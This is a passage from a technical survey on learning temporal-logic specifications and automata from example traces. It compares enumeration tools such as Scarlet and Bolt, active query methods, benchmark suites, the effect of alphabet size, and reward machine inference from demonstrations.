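For each formula, the program stores a row of bits per trace, with one bit for each position that records whether the formula is true there. Computing the bits of a larger formula from those of its parts takes only a few machine operations. The program flips every bit for ¬, takes the bitwise AND of two rows for ∧, and shifts the row one place to the left for X, adding a 0 at the end. For F, it takes the bitwise OR of the row and a copy shifted left by 1, then repeats this on the result with shifts of 2, 4 and so on, so 0001 becomes 0011 and then 1111. Six shifts are enough for a trace with 64 positions.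 U works similarly.

Suppose that the sample has one positive trace, ∅ ∅ c o, and one negative trace, ∅ ∅ o c, in which the agent visits the office before fetching coffee. These are some of the tables:

| Formula | ∅ ∅ c o (positive) | ∅ ∅ o c (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0010 | 0001 |
| o | 0001 | 0010 |
| F c | 1110 | 1111 |
| ¬F c | 0001 | 0000 |
| G o | 0001 | 0000 |
| XX c | 1000 | 0100 |
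| FG o | 1111 | 0000 |

A formula fits if its first bit is 1 on the positive trace and 0 on the negative one. None of the ten formulas of size 1 or 2 fits. At size 3, XX c ("coffee at the third moment") and FG o ("at the office at the end") both fit, and so does GF o, which has the same table as FG o.

Two formulas are *observationally equivalent* if their tables are identical. ¬F c ("no more coffee from now on") and G o ("at the office from now on") have different meanings, but they have the same truth value at every position in these two traces. The program can keep only the first formula it finds for each table and is still guaranteed to find the smallest size, by the same replacement argument that Bordais and Neider use to bound formula size.

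In this example, the 44 formulas of size 3 produce only 16 new tables, so the program evaluates 160 formulas of size 4 instead of 272. The savings accumulate as the formulas grow.

Longer or additional traces reduce these savings, because fewer formulas share a table when each table has more bits. If the agent steps away at the end of the positive trace, which becomes ∅ ∅ c o ∅, then ¬F c has the bits 00011 and G o has 00000, so the program must keep both. Adding a trace that consists of the single label ∅ has the same effect, because ¬F c is true on it and G o is false.

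The tables also take more memory. With 200 traces of 64 positions each, every formula takes 12,800 bits, or 1,600 bytes. Storing all 84.7 million formulas of size 8 over ten propositions would take about 136 gigabytes. Merging equivalent formulas reduces this, but it helps least on samples like this one.

In their slides, Valizadeh and colleagues write that bottom-up enumeration solves small problems but that scaling is unsolved. They therefore designed their tool to find a formula that is not too far from the smallest. According to Neider and Roy, the tool relaxes the equivalence check. If a sample is too large, the tool divides the traces into smaller groups, finds a formula for each group and joins the results with Boolean operators. Neider and Roy call it perhaps the most scalable of the methods they survey, but the only guarantee they list for it is that its formulas fit the sample.

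### Scarlet searches for ordered patterns

Raha and colleagues' tool, Scarlet, avoids most formulas by searching for *directed* formulas, which describe events in a fixed order. Each event is a conjunction of propositions or their negations at one position, and the next event follows after either exactly n or at least n steps. The coffee formula is directed, but F c ∧ F o is not, because it leaves the order open. It is equivalent to F(c ∧ F o) ∨ F(o ∧ F c), which joins two directed formulas.

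For each directed formula and each trace, Scarlet stores the positions where the last event of the pattern can occur. On ∅ ∅ c o, the pattern "coffee" can end at position 3. To extend it with a later visit to the office, Scarlet looks up the positions after 3 where o is true and finds position 4. On ∅ ∅ o c, coffee comes last, so the extension fails. Scarlet generates only extensions that occur in some trace of the sample.

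To find formulas with G, Scarlet swaps the positive and negative traces, searches for a directed formula and negates the result. It then combines its formulas with ∧ and ∨. In each round, it tries to join every formula with the five highest-scoring ones. A formula's score is the number of traces it classifies correctly, divided by one more than the square root of its size.

Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from X, F, ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to a Boolean combination of directed formulas. The same holds with G in place of F and the duals of directed formulas in place of directed formulas. Scarlet does not cover "until" or formulas that nest F and G, which excludes a common kind of requirement, G(p → F q), meaning that every request eventually receives an answer.

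The restriction makes Scarlet much faster. Raha and colleagues compared it with Neider and Gavran's SAT-based program on 256 samples with 50 to 2,000 traces, after removing "until" from the older program so that both searched for similar formulas. With a limit of 15 minutes, the SAT-based program ran out of time on 85 samples, a third tool that enumerates formulas on 36, and Scarlet on 13. All three finished on 170 samples, and Scarlet's formula was larger than the others' on only 20 of them.

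Scarlet's running time grew almost linearly with the number of traces, quadratically with their length and almost exponentially with formula size. Performance also depended on the formula's structure. Scarlet could handle up to 50,000 traces for the task of visiting three places in any order, but it failed from 6,000 traces onwards when the order was fixed. Both formulas have size 8, but the first joins three one-event patterns, which Scarlet finds early, while the second is a single pattern with three events.

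Scarlet is also an *anytime* algorithm, meaning it outputs a formula as soon as one fits and then looks for smaller ones. For a task of visiting five places in any order, it found the original formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then spent the rest of its 15 minutes looking for a smaller one. On the samples where it finished, it found its final formula after 10.8 seconds on average but stopped only after 25 seconds.

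### Bolt enumerates first and combines later

Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet cannot reliably find formulas larger than size 15. Their tool, Bolt, first runs the bottom-up enumeration described above, with all the operators, up to size 8. If none of these formulas fits, Bolt combines them using only ∧ and ∨.

After the switch, Bolt can discard most of the bits. Whether φ ∧ ψ is true at the first position depends only on whether φ and ψ are true there, so one bit per trace is enough. For 200 traces of 64 positions, each formula needs 25 bytes instead of 1,600. Many formulas also become equivalent, because they only have to agree at the first position. On 780 randomly selected tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average and at most 48.

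Bolt also removes a formula if another one of the same size or smaller correctly classifies every trace that the first one does. Comparing all pairs would take too long for millions of formulas, so Bolt compares each formula only with a few of the best ones of each size. Even with three per size, this reduced the number of formulas by another factor of 3.5.

For the remaining search, Bolt uses a *beam search*, which keeps only the 100 formulas of each size that classify the most traces correctly and builds larger formulas from pairs of these. If nothing fits by size 70, Bolt splits the positive or the negative traces, whichever are more numerous, into two random halves and finds a formula that separates each half from all the traces of the opposite class. It joins the two formulas with ∨ if it split the positive traces and with ∧ if it split the negative ones.

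If a half is still too hard, Bolt splits it again. In the extreme case, it reaches one positive and one negative trace and picks the smallest building block that separates them. If every such pair can be separated by a building block, Bolt will eventually find a formula that fits. At worst, the result resembles Neider and Gavran's memorising formula.

Bolt does not guarantee a minimal formula, for two reasons. The beam search may discard a formula that classifies few traces correctly but is part of the smallest solution. The second stage cannot put a temporal operator around a formula larger than size 8. For example, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(c ∧ F d))), which requires four events in order, has size 11. Bolt can instead join "a, then b, then c" and "b, then c, then d" with ∧, for a total size of 17. The longer formula also accepts traces such as b c d a b c, in which a, b, c and d never occur in that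 order, so it fits the sample only if no negative trace is of this kind.

### Bolt against Scarlet and the GPU tool

Bathie and colleagues gave each tool 60 seconds for each of 15,595 tasks. A tool solved a task if it returned any formula that fitted the sample. The researchers scored each formula by dividing its size by the size of the smallest formula that any of the tools had found for the same task.

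| | Against Scarlet | Against the GPU tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15,595 | 11,038 |
| Solved by Bolt | 14,374 | 10,259 |
| Solved by the other tool | 11,468 | 10,948 |
| Mean time, Bolt | 2.05 s | 2.56 s |
| Mean time, other tool | 4.21 s | 2.48 s |
| Relative formula size, Bolt | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Relative formula size, other tool | 1.15 | 1.09 |

Bolt solved 92 per cent of the tasks and Scarlet 74 per cent. On more than 70 per cent of the tasks, Bolt was over 100 times as fast, and in 98 per cent of cases its formula was the same size or smaller. Their mean times differ much less because each mean covers only the tasks that the tool solved, and Bolt solved many hard ones. The comparison understates Scarlet's times because Bathie and colleagues stopped timing it when it found its last formula rather than when it finished searching.

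A relative size of 1.01 does not mean that Bolt's formulas are within 1 per cent of the true minimum, because every tool may have failed to find the smallest formula.

Two families account for three quarters of Bolt's 1,221 failures. In one of them, Subset, every event on a list must occur, in any order. Bolt solved 1,082 of the 1,800 Subset tasks, and Scarlet solved 1,304. Bathie and colleagues point out that these formulas match the patterns Scarlet searches for. The counting recurrence may also explain part of the gap, because each event on the list adds a proposition and so increases the number of formulas up to size 8 that Bolt must enumerate, while Scarlet can start from simple patterns such as F a.

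In the Hamming family, the negative traces are copies of a single positive trace with a few bits changed. A fitting formula has to distinguish the positive trace from every copy, and the changed bits can be anywhere in the trace. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet only three. The ratio of Bolt's formula size to the best known size was 1.16, its highest in any family.

To measure what the second stage contributes, Bathie and colleagues ran the enumeration alone. It either found a smallest formula or ran out of time, and it solved fewer tasks than the full version of Bolt. Where both succeeded, the second stage added little to formula size. The timing of the switch matters more. If Bolt enumerates beyond size 8, it runs out of time more often. If it switches earlier, it solves about as many tasks, but takes longer and returns much larger formulas.

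The GPU tool solved 689 more tasks than Bolt, 464 of them in the Subset family, but the two tools are hard to compare. The GPU tool evaluates many formulas in parallel, while Bolt uses no parallel computation. The GPU tool cannot process traces with 64 or more positions, so Bathie and colleagues left out 4,557 tasks. It takes about 0.75 seconds to start, which makes Bolt much faster on easy tasks. It also uses fewer operators than Bolt, so a difference in formula size may reflect the choice of operators rather than the quality of the search.

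### Keeping every candidate and asking for one more trace

All these tools stop when they find a formula that fits, even if many others fit equally well. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use enumeration to keep all the candidates and choose between them by asking a teacher whether individual traces are acceptable, so the teacher never has to approve a formula.

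Their program starts with ten marked traces, enumerates all formulas up to a size limit, and keeps those that fit as candidates. It takes one of the smallest as its current answer, picks a rival, and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. On the two-trace coffee sample, for example, XX c and F(c ∧ F o) both fit, but only the second accepts the trace c o. The teacher then labels the trace, which eliminates one of the two and every other candidate that misclassifies it. If no trace separates the two, they are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking the teacher.

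Roy and Huang tested the program with a simulated teacher on 20 formulas of sizes 2 to 7 over three propositions. They set the size limit to one more than the size of the hidden formula, so the program never searched far past the right size. For the largest hidden formulas, it generated up to 5.1 million formulas. Their grammar has six leaves (three propositions and their negations), three unary operators and four binary ones, and the recurrence gives 17.7 million formulas up to size 8 for this grammar. The program generates fewer because it limits how deeply temporal operators can nest and skips some redundant forms.

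When the program compared its answer with all the other remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 100 runs. After the first ten traces, it needed 6.2 more verdicts on average. For formulas of size 7, the total was about 21 verdicts, close to the 22 needed to narrow five million candidates to one by repeated halving. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, because each verdict might eliminate only one group of equivalent formulas.

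They also tested 16 formulas in four small simulated environments, including the coffee formula on the office grid. The program could query only runs that the environment allows. It succeeded in all 80 trials, with 2.5 further verdicts on average. A trial succeeded if the inferred formula agreed with the target on every run the environment allows, even if the two differed on other runs. In a taxi environment, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are interchangeable, because no delivery can happen without a pickup.

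To succeed, the program must compare its answer with rivals thoroughly. When it stopped after failing to separate its answer from three rivals, it succeeded in only 40 of the 80 runs in the environments. Those three rivals were often other ways of writing the current answer, while different candidates remained further down the list.

The teacher can also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the program used hints to restrict the search, correct ones reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16 per cent, but incorrect ones reduced the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent. When the program used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, incorrect hints did no harm as long as it compared every rival. Roy and Huang simulated the hints and assumed they were translated correctly into formulas, so the results do not show how well people would give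 hints.

Roy and Huang also replaced the enumeration with a SAT encoding similar to Neider and Gavran's. For targets of size 7, enumeration took 8.8 seconds and the SAT version took 22.4. Enumeration was also faster for every smaller size, although the differences were slight for the smallest formulas.

But enumeration needs more memory. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from 8 to 9, one enumeration run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes. The SAT version needed only 0.6 gigabytes, but it finished two of eight runs within ten minutes, and none of eight with a limit of 10. In all 16 runs, the SAT version had already found a formula equivalent to the target and spent the remaining time ruling out differently numbered versions of formulas it had already considered.

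## Alphabet size, formula size and what the benchmarks leave out

An additional proposition adds fairly little work for a program that enumerates formulas, because a short formula has few leaves where a proposition can appear. For a program that infers automata, the additional proposition doubles the number of possible labels, and every state needs a transition for every label.

### From propositions to letters

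Inference tools treat each label as one letter of the alphabet. In the file format described on the documentation page *SCARLET*, for example, 1,0,1;0,0,0 is a trace of two letters over the propositions p, q and r. At the first step p and r are true, and at the second all three are false.

A machine with n states and m letters has n·m transitions, and each can lead to any of the n states. This makes n^(n·m) possible transition tables, before anyone decides which states accept. For four states, the numbers are:

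| Propositions | Letters | Transition tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 8 | 256 | 3 × 10^616 |

Each new proposition squares the number of tables, but going from two propositions to ten raises the number of formulas of size 5 only from 1,808 to 49,360.

These figures overstate the work of a SAT solver, which does not go through the tables one by one. The part of its input that describes transitions grows only in proportion to the number of letters. A larger alphabet also makes the prefix tree bigger, because traces that use many different letters share fewer prefixes. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* reports tree sizes for five-letter samples derived from parity games. The tree grows about fourfold with each additional step in the traces, from 3,214 nodes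 at length 5 to 3.4 million at length 10. Merging equivalent nodes reduces the larger tree to about 444,000 nodes.

### Labels that never occur and guards that cover many labels

In most environments, many combinations of propositions are impossible. On the office grid, only nine of the 256 labels occur. With nine letters, a four-state machine has 4.7 × 10^21 possible transition tables instead of 3 × 10^616. A program benefits from this even without a list of the impossible labels, because a letter that never appears in the sample places no constraint on the machine, so the transitions on that letter can lead anywhere.

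The transition table can also be shortened by replacing single letters with *guards*, Boolean formulas that specify which labels a transition applies to. Parac and colleagues use a version of the coffee task in which stepping on a decoration (d) ends the run in failure. Their machine has two states from which the run can continue, so a full table would need 512 entries. They use five guards instead, which contain ten propositions or negated propositions in total. For instance, the guard c ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬d leads from "no coffee" to "coffee in hand". It doesn't restrict the other five propositions, so it covers 32 labels.

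Guards also shrink the search. Parac and colleagues allow at most one edge from one state to another. Each edge's guard can require, forbid or ignore each of the eight propositions, which makes 6,561 possible guards. With two ordinary and two final states, there are six possible edges and about 8 × 10^22 ways to assign guards to them, including some that make the automaton nondeterministic. Full transition tables for the same two ordinary states could be filled in about 10^308 ways.

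The restriction rules out some machines; for example, a single edge of this kind cannot express "coffee or mail". Guards also do not remove the worst case. In the hard samples that Bordais and colleagues constructed for formulas, nothing changes over time, and the only difficulty is choosing which propositions to mention. Guards help most when a task depends on few propositions and the data make those propositions easy to identify.

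### What the test suites contain

The table below compares common test suites. The train-gate row describes a simulated controller for a railway crossing, a case study in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026). OfficeWorld is an office grid, and in WaterWorld the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. The state counts for both include the final "done" state but not the failure state.

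| Suite | Alphabet | Target | Sample | Origin of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbadingo One | 2 letters | about 64–512 states | 1,521–87,500 strings of up to 21 letters | random DFAs |
| Dell'Erba and colleagues | 2 letters | 10–16 states | 500–800 strings | random DFAs |
| Laumen and colleagues, random problems | 2 letters | 4–23 states | 20 strings of 30 letters, with their prefixes | random DFAs |
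| Decomposition study | 2–10 letters | 4–10 states in the solutions | 5–100 words per class, at most 10 letters long | generated sets of ordered tasks |
| Bolt suite | usually grows with the formula | ten families | 5, 20 or 100 traces per class, with 16, 32 or 64 steps | mostly generated formulas |
| Roy and Huang, first test | 3 propositions, 8 letters | formulas of size 2–7 | 10 traces, then queries | chosen formulas |
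| Train-gate model | 3 propositions, 5 letters | automaton with clocks | 25–750 traces per class, up to 19 steps | hand-written model |
| OfficeWorld | 8 propositions, 9 letters that occur | 3–5 states | runs of up to 500 or 1,000 steps | hand-written tasks |
| WaterWorld | 6 propositions, up to 64 letters | 4–6 states | runs of up to 150 steps | hand-written tasks |

No suite in the table combines a large alphabet with a large machine. The suites with many machine states have two letters, the number a single proposition provides, and those with six or eight propositions have at most six states. The results for 16 or 23 states are therefore weak evidence about a task with 16 stages and eight propositions.

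The Bolt suite, which Bathie and colleagues assembled from all the public benchmarks they knew of, is the most varied. It has ten families:

| Family | Formulas | Tasks | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | common specification patterns | 81 | 100% |
| Ordered Sequence | a U (b U (c U …)) | 2,160 | 100% |
| Subword | F(a ∧ X F(b ∧ …)) | 1,256 | 94% |
| Subset | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ … | 1,800 | 60% |
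| Hamming | none; traces differ in a few bits | 500 | 61% |
| Single counter | steps of a counter | 46 | 48% |
| Double counter | steps of counters | 18 | 39% |
| Nim | the game of Nim | 63 | 35% |
| Random conjuncts | several formulas joined by ∧ | 8,172 | 99% |
| Random Boolean combinations | patterns such as F(p ∧ X(q ∧ X r)), combined at random | 1,499 | 96% |

Random conjuncts make up more than half of the tasks, and Bolt solved nearly all of them, which raised its overall success rate to 92 per cent. If every family counted equally, the rate would be 73 per cent. The counter and Nim families come from a competition for programs that construct systems from specifications, so nobody designed their formulas to test inference. Bolt solved 51 of these 127 tasks.

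The suite also makes it hard to separate the effect of alphabet size from that of formula size. In Ordered Sequence, Subset and Subword, each additional event adds a new proposition to the alphabet and two, three or four nodes to the formula. If a tool fails on a longer list of events, the cause may be the larger alphabet or the larger formula.

### Timeouts with six, eight and ten letters

The decomposition study varies the alphabet more systematically. Its tool searches for the group of small DFAs with the fewest total states, where a group accepts a trace only if every DFA in it does. The time limit was ten minutes for each of the 5,100 samples.

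| Letters | Samples | Timeouts | Share | States in the solutions | Samples solved with 4 or 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 0 | 0% | 4–5 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,090 | 0 | 0% | 4–6 | 13% |
| 6 | 1,150 | 231 | 20% | 4–8 | 21% |
| 8 | 1,190 | 501 | 42% | 4–10 | 27% |
| 10 | 1,210 | 427 | 35% | 4–10 | 34% |

The timeouts seem to show that the tool copes with four letters but not with six. This comparison should exclude the two-letter group, which has no samples with more than 60 words per class because two letters allow too few different short words to fill larger samples. The other groups share the same 109 combinations of sample size and word length, with ten samples for each, and the larger alphabets add only 60 to 120 samples of very short words. Differences in the amount of data therefore cannot explain the jump from no timeouts to 231.

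But the rule behind the sample also changes, because the number of tasks in the rule equals the number of letters. A ten-letter sample therefore comes from a more complicated rule than a four-letter sample does, and the experiment cannot show whether the extra letters or the more complicated rule caused the timeouts.

Sample size matters at least as much. With up to 25 words per class, the tool solved every sample, even with a ten-letter alphabet. With 60 or more words per class and an alphabet of at least six letters, it timed out on 831 of 1,140 samples, or 73 per cent. Longer words were not consistently harder. Across all alphabets, 225 of 650 samples timed out when the maximum word length was six, compared with 141 of 710 when it was ten.

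Timeouts probably fall between eight and ten letters because each letter appears less often when the same number of words covers a larger alphabet. The sample then constrains each transition less, so a very small group of DFAs is more likely to fit. The last column of the table supports this explanation, as the share of samples that need only four or five states rises from 13 per cent with four letters to 34 per cent with ten. Timeouts should hardly distort these shares, because the tool tries the smallest groups first. The study concludes that larger alphabets require more states, which is true of the largest solutions, but very small solutions also become more common.

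### Removing propositions from the train-gate model

Ho and colleagues deliberately enlarge the alphabet. They infer formulas in *metric interval temporal logic*, which adds time limits to the temporal operators, so F[0,2] q means that q becomes true within two time units. Their program looks for pairs of positive and negative traces that have the same labels but different delays. It then adds a proposition that distinguishes them, such as "r is false at some point within the next 18 time units". Once it has enough of these, it deletes the delays and passes the traces to Bolt, which treats the new propositions like any others.

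In the train-gate case, the positive traces follow the controller's timing rules, and the negative traces come from the same controller with all those rules switched off. Bolt took 33 seconds for 100 traces per class but timed out with 300 or more. Ho and colleagues then pruned the propositions, keeping a smallest set that still distinguished the traces. With pruning, Bolt finished in about two minutes for 300 traces per class and seven minutes for 600, but timed out at 750.

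Ho and colleagues attribute the timeouts to an exact search over an exponentially large space. Bolt's search is exhaustive only up to size 8, but this stage alone could cause problems. At 300 traces per class, the program had added four timing propositions to the original three. The counting recurrence in the previous section gives about 26 million formulas of size 8 for seven propositions. Storing the truth values of one formula on 600 traces of 19 steps takes about 1.4 kilobytes, so storing them for every formula would take 37 gigabytes before Bolt merges equivalent formulas. With five propositions, there would be nine million formulas.

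The amount of data was not unusual, since these 600 traces have at most 11,400 positions and the largest samples in the Bolt suite have 12,800. The suite's formulas are often short enough for Bolt to find one early and stop, but the formulas inferred in the train-gate case had 37 operators on average, even with 100 or fewer traces per class.

Pruning the propositions made the formulas even longer, raising the average from 37 operators to about 64, which few people could read. Ho and colleagues tested the formulas on 10,000 new traces, half of them positive, in 12 combinations of trace length and sample size. Pruning also lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12, from 85 to 80 per cent on average. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 84 to 65 per cent.

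All 12 tests used samples of at most 100 traces per class, which Bolt can handle without pruning. The study does not report accuracy for larger samples, where pruning is necessary, so the loss of accuracy from scaling up remains unknown. More data may make up for some of this loss, but it did not always help in these tests. For traces of up to 19 steps, accuracy without pruning fell from 85 to 81 per cent as the sample grew from 25 to 100 traces per class.

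### Samples with a known short answer

Almost every suite in the table starts from a rule that its designers chose. For most families in the Bolt suite, a script translates a formula into a DFA and samples traces that the DFA accepts and traces that it rejects. The original formula always fits the sample, so the smallest fitting formula is never larger than the one the designers chose.

Recorded behaviour is not guaranteed to fit a small formula. Suppose 200 different traces are labelled by coin toss. Any given formula then fits with probability 2^−200, so a program would need to consider about 2^200 formulas to expect a fit. With ten propositions, that means searching up to size 50 or more. Real records are not labelled at random, but nothing ensures that the formula they need is closer to size 8 than to size 50. The Hamming family is the only one in the Bolt suite without a hidden formula,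 and it is among the harder large families.

Sometimes no automaton or formula fits the examples. Ho and colleagues describe a scheduler that starts and finishes two jobs. In one run the first job takes 3.5 time units, and in another it takes 12.5 and misses its deadline. Both runs produce the same four labels in the same order, so no DFA or LTLf formula over these labels can accept one and reject the other. This cannot happen in a suite whose designers start from a formula, because they choose propositions that can express it.

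Synthetic traces can also make a task too easy. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) reports that on purely random traces, the algorithms reliably found shortcuts instead of the formula that generated the sample. The researchers therefore mixed random traces with a characteristic sample of the target's smallest DFA, for a total of 500 traces per class.

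The coffee formula shows how such a shortcut can arise. Suppose a script draws 100 positive traces of 32 steps at random from all those that satisfy F(c ∧ F o), with each of the four labels equally likely. Each trace almost certainly contains the label {c, o}, and no negative trace can contain it, so the smaller formula F(c ∧ o) has a 99 per cent chance of fitting the whole sample. That formula requires the agent to be at the coffee machine and the office at the same moment, which is impossible on the office grid. Since the Bolt suite counts any fitting formula as a solution, its success rates do not measure how often a tool recovers the intended rule.

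Missing labels in recorded behaviour cause the opposite problem. Parac and colleagues describe a variant of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office has therefore collected coffee, so a learner that looks for the smallest automaton leaves out the coffee step. That automaton works only as long as there is no other way into the office. One remedy is to generate traces that the environment cannot produce and mark them as negative, but someone has to choose how long these traces should be.

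### How short real specifications are

One defense of these suites is that the rules people want are usually short. The fixed formulas in the Bolt suite go back to Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's 1999 catalogue of patterns that engineers commonly use. Bathie and colleagues describe these formulas as rather small and typically easy. Engineers write specifications for other people to read, so short formulas are reasonable targets for a tool meant to recover such specifications.

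Results from industry offer some support. The DFAs that Laumen and colleagues inferred for bugs in ASML's control software had only two to six states, although no small answer had been planted in the data. But each DFA describes a single bug, and a complete system must meet many requirements at once. Twenty requirements of size 5, joined by ∧, make a formula of size 119. Bolt's 99 per cent success rate on random conjuncts, which have this form, is encouraging. People can also read such a formula one requirement at a time.

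But a short target formula does not guarantee a short result. Ho and colleagues also tested their program on four common timing patterns with two to four operators each, such as "whenever p is false, q follows within two time units". Given 40 traces per class, the program returned formulas that fitted the samples but averaged between nine and eleven operators, depending on its settings.

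## Inferring task machines from demonstrations

Most of the methods described so far start from traces labeled positive or negative, but demonstrations come without labels. An observer sees the environment states the demonstrator visits and the actions it takes, but not the rewards it seeks or the machine state that guides its choices.

The agent's actions can still reveal the machine. In the coffee run from the first section, the agent stands in the same cell just before and just after it fetches coffee, but it walks down to the office only the second time. Its position cannot explain the difference, so its memory must have changed. The label histories at those two moments, ∅ and ∅ c ∅, must therefore lead to different machine states. Two such histories form a *distinguishing pair*.

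Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer reward machines from these pairs. They call the pairs negative examples, although their data contain no negative traces. Their environments have finitely many states, each with one known label.

If an agent acts differently in two machine states, the states must be different. They may still be different if it acts the same way in both, since an agent may take the same corridor whether or not it has coffee.

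A single run is also weak evidence if the demonstrator acts partly at random. Shehab and colleagues therefore compare policies, which give the probability of each action. They record the demonstrator's action probabilities for every environment state and every label history that can lead there, and call the result a prefix tree policy. The demonstrator uses only the environment state and the machine state, so two histories that lead to the same machine state must give the same probabilities in every environment state that both can reach.

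The method needs some randomness in the demonstrator's choices, because a demonstrator that always took the best route would reveal only the histories along that route. It therefore assumes a demonstrator that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by the entropy of its choices. Such a demonstrator prefers better actions but takes every action with positive probability, so every possible history eventually appears.

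### From pairs to the smallest machine

The search uses the same kind of transition variables as Heule and Verwer's SAT encoding for DFAs, but no state accepts or rejects. The solver must satisfy two conditions:

- Each label leads from each machine state to exactly one next state.
- The two histories in each distinguishing pair end in different machine states.

The program expresses the second condition by writing the transitions for each label as a table of zeros and ones. Multiplying the tables along a history gives a list with a single 1, which marks the machine state where the history ends. The lists for the two histories must have their 1s in different places.

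An optional third condition is that if a label leads into a machine state, the machine must stay in that state when the label repeats. This suits tasks where the length of each stage doesn't matter.

The program starts with one machine state and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. With one state, all histories end in the same state, so the machine cannot separate the coffee pair. With two states, four machines separate ∅ from ∅ c ∅. In two of them, c leads from the initial state to the second one and ∅ changes nothing. These two differ only in whether a second visit to the coffee machine takes the coffee away. In the other two, every ∅ switches the state, so the state tracks uneventful steps instead of whether the agent has coffee. The optional condition rules out three of the four and leaves the machine in which the agent picks up coffee once and keeps it.

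After finding the machine states, the program can infer the rewards by treating each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend only on the machine state and the label. This step is the first to use the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. The search for the machine requires only a policy that some reward machine could have produced.

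### How long the histories must be

Longer histories can produce new distinguishing pairs, so the program needs a criterion for stopping. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|·u² are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states.

Suppose an inferred machine separates all pairs up to that length but fails on a longer pair. When the true and inferred machines run side by side on a history, each step has a combination of the environment state and both machine states. There are at most |S|·u·u combinations, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the stretch between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that is still possible in the environment and ends in the same combination. Repeated cuts bring both histories within the limit. On the shortened histories, the true machine still ends in two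 different states, after which the demonstrator acts differently, and the inferred machine still ends in one. The inferred machine therefore fails on a pair within the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

Their main example is a patrol on a 4-by-4 grid with four rooms, which the agent must visit in the order A, B, C, D. The machine's four states record which room comes next. The theorem's guarantee requires 16 · 4² = 256 steps, and four labels could form about 10^154 histories of that length. In practice, histories of up to six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their three non-initial states.

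| Task | Environment states | Depth | Distinguishing pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, repeated labels ignored | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, repeated labels kept | 16 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
| Patrol with a hallway, repeated labels ignored | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |

The first two rows show the effect of the optional condition. If repetitions don't matter, AAABC is equivalent to ABC, and the program keeps only the shortest version of each pair. This removes 96 per cent of the pairs and makes the solver almost nine times as fast. Shehab and colleagues report that most of the time is saved earlier, when the program translates the pairs into clauses. The whole procedure becomes orders of magnitude faster, but the machine cannot express a task such as "stay in room A for three steps".

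In the third row, the grid is smaller, and a hallway with its own label, H, separates the rooms. The shortest history that leads to the last machine state is now AHBHC instead of ABC, and the depth used rises from six to nine. The theoretical limit, however, falls from 256 to 144 because the grid has fewer cells. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how much data a task needs.

The limit is also useless for a finely divided continuous environment. In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach three poses, and divided its joint angles and velocities into about 17.4 million states. For a machine with three states, the theorem would require histories of 157 million steps, but their runs lasted 160 steps.

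### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (April 2026), by the same three researchers, drops the assumption that the labels are known, so the solver also has to assign a label to every environment state. On the patrol grid, it must infer which cells belong to the same room while also inferring the order of the rooms.

The encoding barely grows. With four labels and four machine states, 64 variables describe the machine and another 64 describe the labelling. The number of candidates grows far more, since even with the first cell's label fixed, there are about 1.1 billion labellings for each of the 4.3 billion transition tables. A depth of |S|·u² is still sufficient.

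Histories are now sequences of cells. There are far more of these than sequences of labels, because many routes lead through the same rooms. The program also can't shorten a history by dropping repeated labels, since it has no information about which cells share a label. The patrol grid produced 6,895 histories at depth 6 and 382,000 at depth 9, an almost fourfold increase with each step. At that rate, there would be about 10^149 histories at the theoretical depth of 256.

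At depth 9, the histories formed 414 million distinguishing pairs, which took up 24.76 gigabytes. Nearly all of these pairs were redundant, because the solver recovered the true machine and rooms from a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell, or at most 80,000 in total. All 36 solutions were renamings of the true one, with six ways to rename the machine states and six ways to rename the labels.

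The active version tries to avoid collecting them. It first finds every solution at depth 6. There are 1,152, or 32 different ones if each appears under all 36 renamings. It then looks for two longer histories that end in the same cell, where ideally half the candidates send both histories to the same machine state and half send them to different states. It queries the demonstrator for how it would act after each history. If the actions differ, every candidate that sends both histories to the same state is wrong.

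If the actions are the same, the program learns nothing, because the same action can be correct in two different machine states. Roy and Huang's queries about temporal formulas are more informative, because either answer rules out a candidate.

With up to 250 queries for each additional step, the active version reached the correct answer by depth 13 in 29 of 30 trials when it compared 200 candidates at a time, and in 25 when it compared 100. Randomly chosen pairs still left 378 candidates on average. The table compares the costs of the exhaustive and active versions:

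| | All histories | Active queries |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Distinguishing pairs | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

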